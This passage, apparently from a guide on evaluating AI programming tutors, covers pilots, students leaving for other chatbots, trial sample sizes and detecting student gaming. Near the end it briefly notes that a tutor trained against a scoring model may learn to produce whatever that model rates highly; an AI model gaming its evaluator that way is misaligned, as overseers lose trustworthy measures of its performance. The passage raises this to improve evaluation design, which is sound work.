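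Expert ratings of a tutor's responses don't measure what students do with them. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, examined 10,235 programming submissions from students who had used one of two tutors. They checked whether students acted on the feedback and applied it correctly, and found large differences between the tutors that ratings of teaching quality had missed. The tutors ran in different semesters, so the students may have differed too, but the measure is worth copying.

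### A classroom pilot

In a pilot, a few classes use the tutor for several weeks. This is the first stage that can reveal whether students get bored, pass tricks on to their friends, or stop using the tutor.

A developer can begin safely by having a person approve each message. In the British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a supervising tutor described overriding the model because students "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question. The developer can collect such overrides and turn them into new scripts.

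When a student leaves for another chatbot, the tutor's log shows only that the messages stopped, so departures need a separate measure. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) gives an instructor's account of a tutor that was excellent for willing students but useless for those who wanted the answer, since an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". Evaluators can ask students anonymously after each session whether they used another chatbot, and why. The reason matters because it affects what needs fixing. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, one student switched to ChatGPT because the tutor did not seem to think hard enough about the problem, and stricter or looser rules on answers would not have fixed that.

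In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 20 of 132 programming students (15%) reported using another chatbot during the experiment. The rate was 23% among the 30 students whose tutor asked guiding questions and had full context, and 9% to 15% in the other groups. The difference wasn't significant, and a study would need about 230 students per group to reliably tell 23% from 13%.

The same experiment suggests that message counts shouldn't be treated as a measure of engagement. Students sent 11.1 queries per problem when the questioning tutor lacked context, compared with 4.1 to 5.1 in the other groups. The students whose tutor lacked context may have sent more only because they had to explain more.

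Pilots mislead mainly because they are small and new. *EduGuard* (2026) includes a pilot with 10 students. If no student in a pilot that size leaves for another chatbot, the true rate of leaving could still be about 25%. Novelty may also hold students' attention for a few weeks, and teachers who volunteer may supervise more closely than others would.

### A randomized trial and its size

Only a randomized trial with a test taken without help can show whether a new response improves learning. The comparison group should use the same tutor without the new response, so that the trial measures the effect of the response rather than the effect of having a tutor. The test should use new problems, and students should take a second test some weeks later. Researchers should include every student they assigned in the analysis, even those who hardly used the tutor, as was the case for most students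 given the assistant in the Maryland trial.

The necessary number of students depends on the size of the effect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the formula is

students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²

where the effect is in standard deviations. For a gain of 0.2, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392, or about 400 students per group.

A response to gaming, however, should mainly help students who game. In the 2004 classes, eight of 70 students (11%) gamed frequently, so each group would need 392 / 0.11, or about 3,600 students, to include 392 frequent gamers. Comparing the average scores of all students would take about 32,000 students per group, because a gain of 0.2 among 11% of students and none among the rest raises the average by only 0.022.

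Published studies of responses to gaming are much smaller. The American test of Scooter had about 50 students in each group, which gives roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting an overall gain of 0.2. Each group would have contained only five or six frequent gamers. If a study this small finds no significant gain, that does not show that the response fails. If it does find one, it probably overestimates the gain, because a difference must be about 0.4 or more to reach significance with 50 students per group.

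Even large differences can be inconclusive. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students who used a language model with guidance scored 14 points higher on the final exam than those who didn't use one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 points lower to 31 points higher. The study also grouped students by how they actually used the model, so the groups may have differed from the start.

A pre-test that correlates at 0.7 with the final test roughly halves the number of students needed. Assigning whole classes to the same version of the tutor stops students with different versions from swapping tricks, but it requires more students. With 25 students per class and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between classes, the number needed per group rises from 392 to more than 1,300.

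Researchers also have to identify frequent gamers before the trial begins, using several weeks of ordinary use. If they instead select students who game during the trial, and the response has already stopped some students from gaming, they will be comparing different kinds of students. If only half of the students they label as frequent gamers really are, and the others gain nothing, the average effect among labeled students falls by half, to 0.1, and the trial needs four times as many of them.

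A single school can't run a trial this large, but a company with many schools could, or several schools could pool their results. A school on its own can still run the earlier stages and look for large harms.

### Using one detector to respond and another to measure

Students who learn to avoid a detector can also make the tutor's response look more effective than it is. Suppose students game on 10% of steps and the detector catches 70% of those, so it correctly flags 7% of all steps. When the tutor starts responding to very fast clicks, students learn to wait a few seconds between hints. If the detector now catches only 35% of the gaming, it correctly flags 3.5% of steps. Gaming appears to have halved, although students still game on 10% of steps.

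The same problem arises when one language model both removes leaks and counts them, as seems to have happened in the tests of leakage defenses. A model whose scores were used to reward the tutor during training is also a poor judge, because the tutor may have learned to produce whatever that model scores highly.

To measure gaming, a trial should therefore have people label a random sample of conversations without knowing which version of the tutor each student used, or at least use a detector that played no part in the tutor's responses. The unassisted test is safer still, because students can't raise their scores on it by changing how they click.
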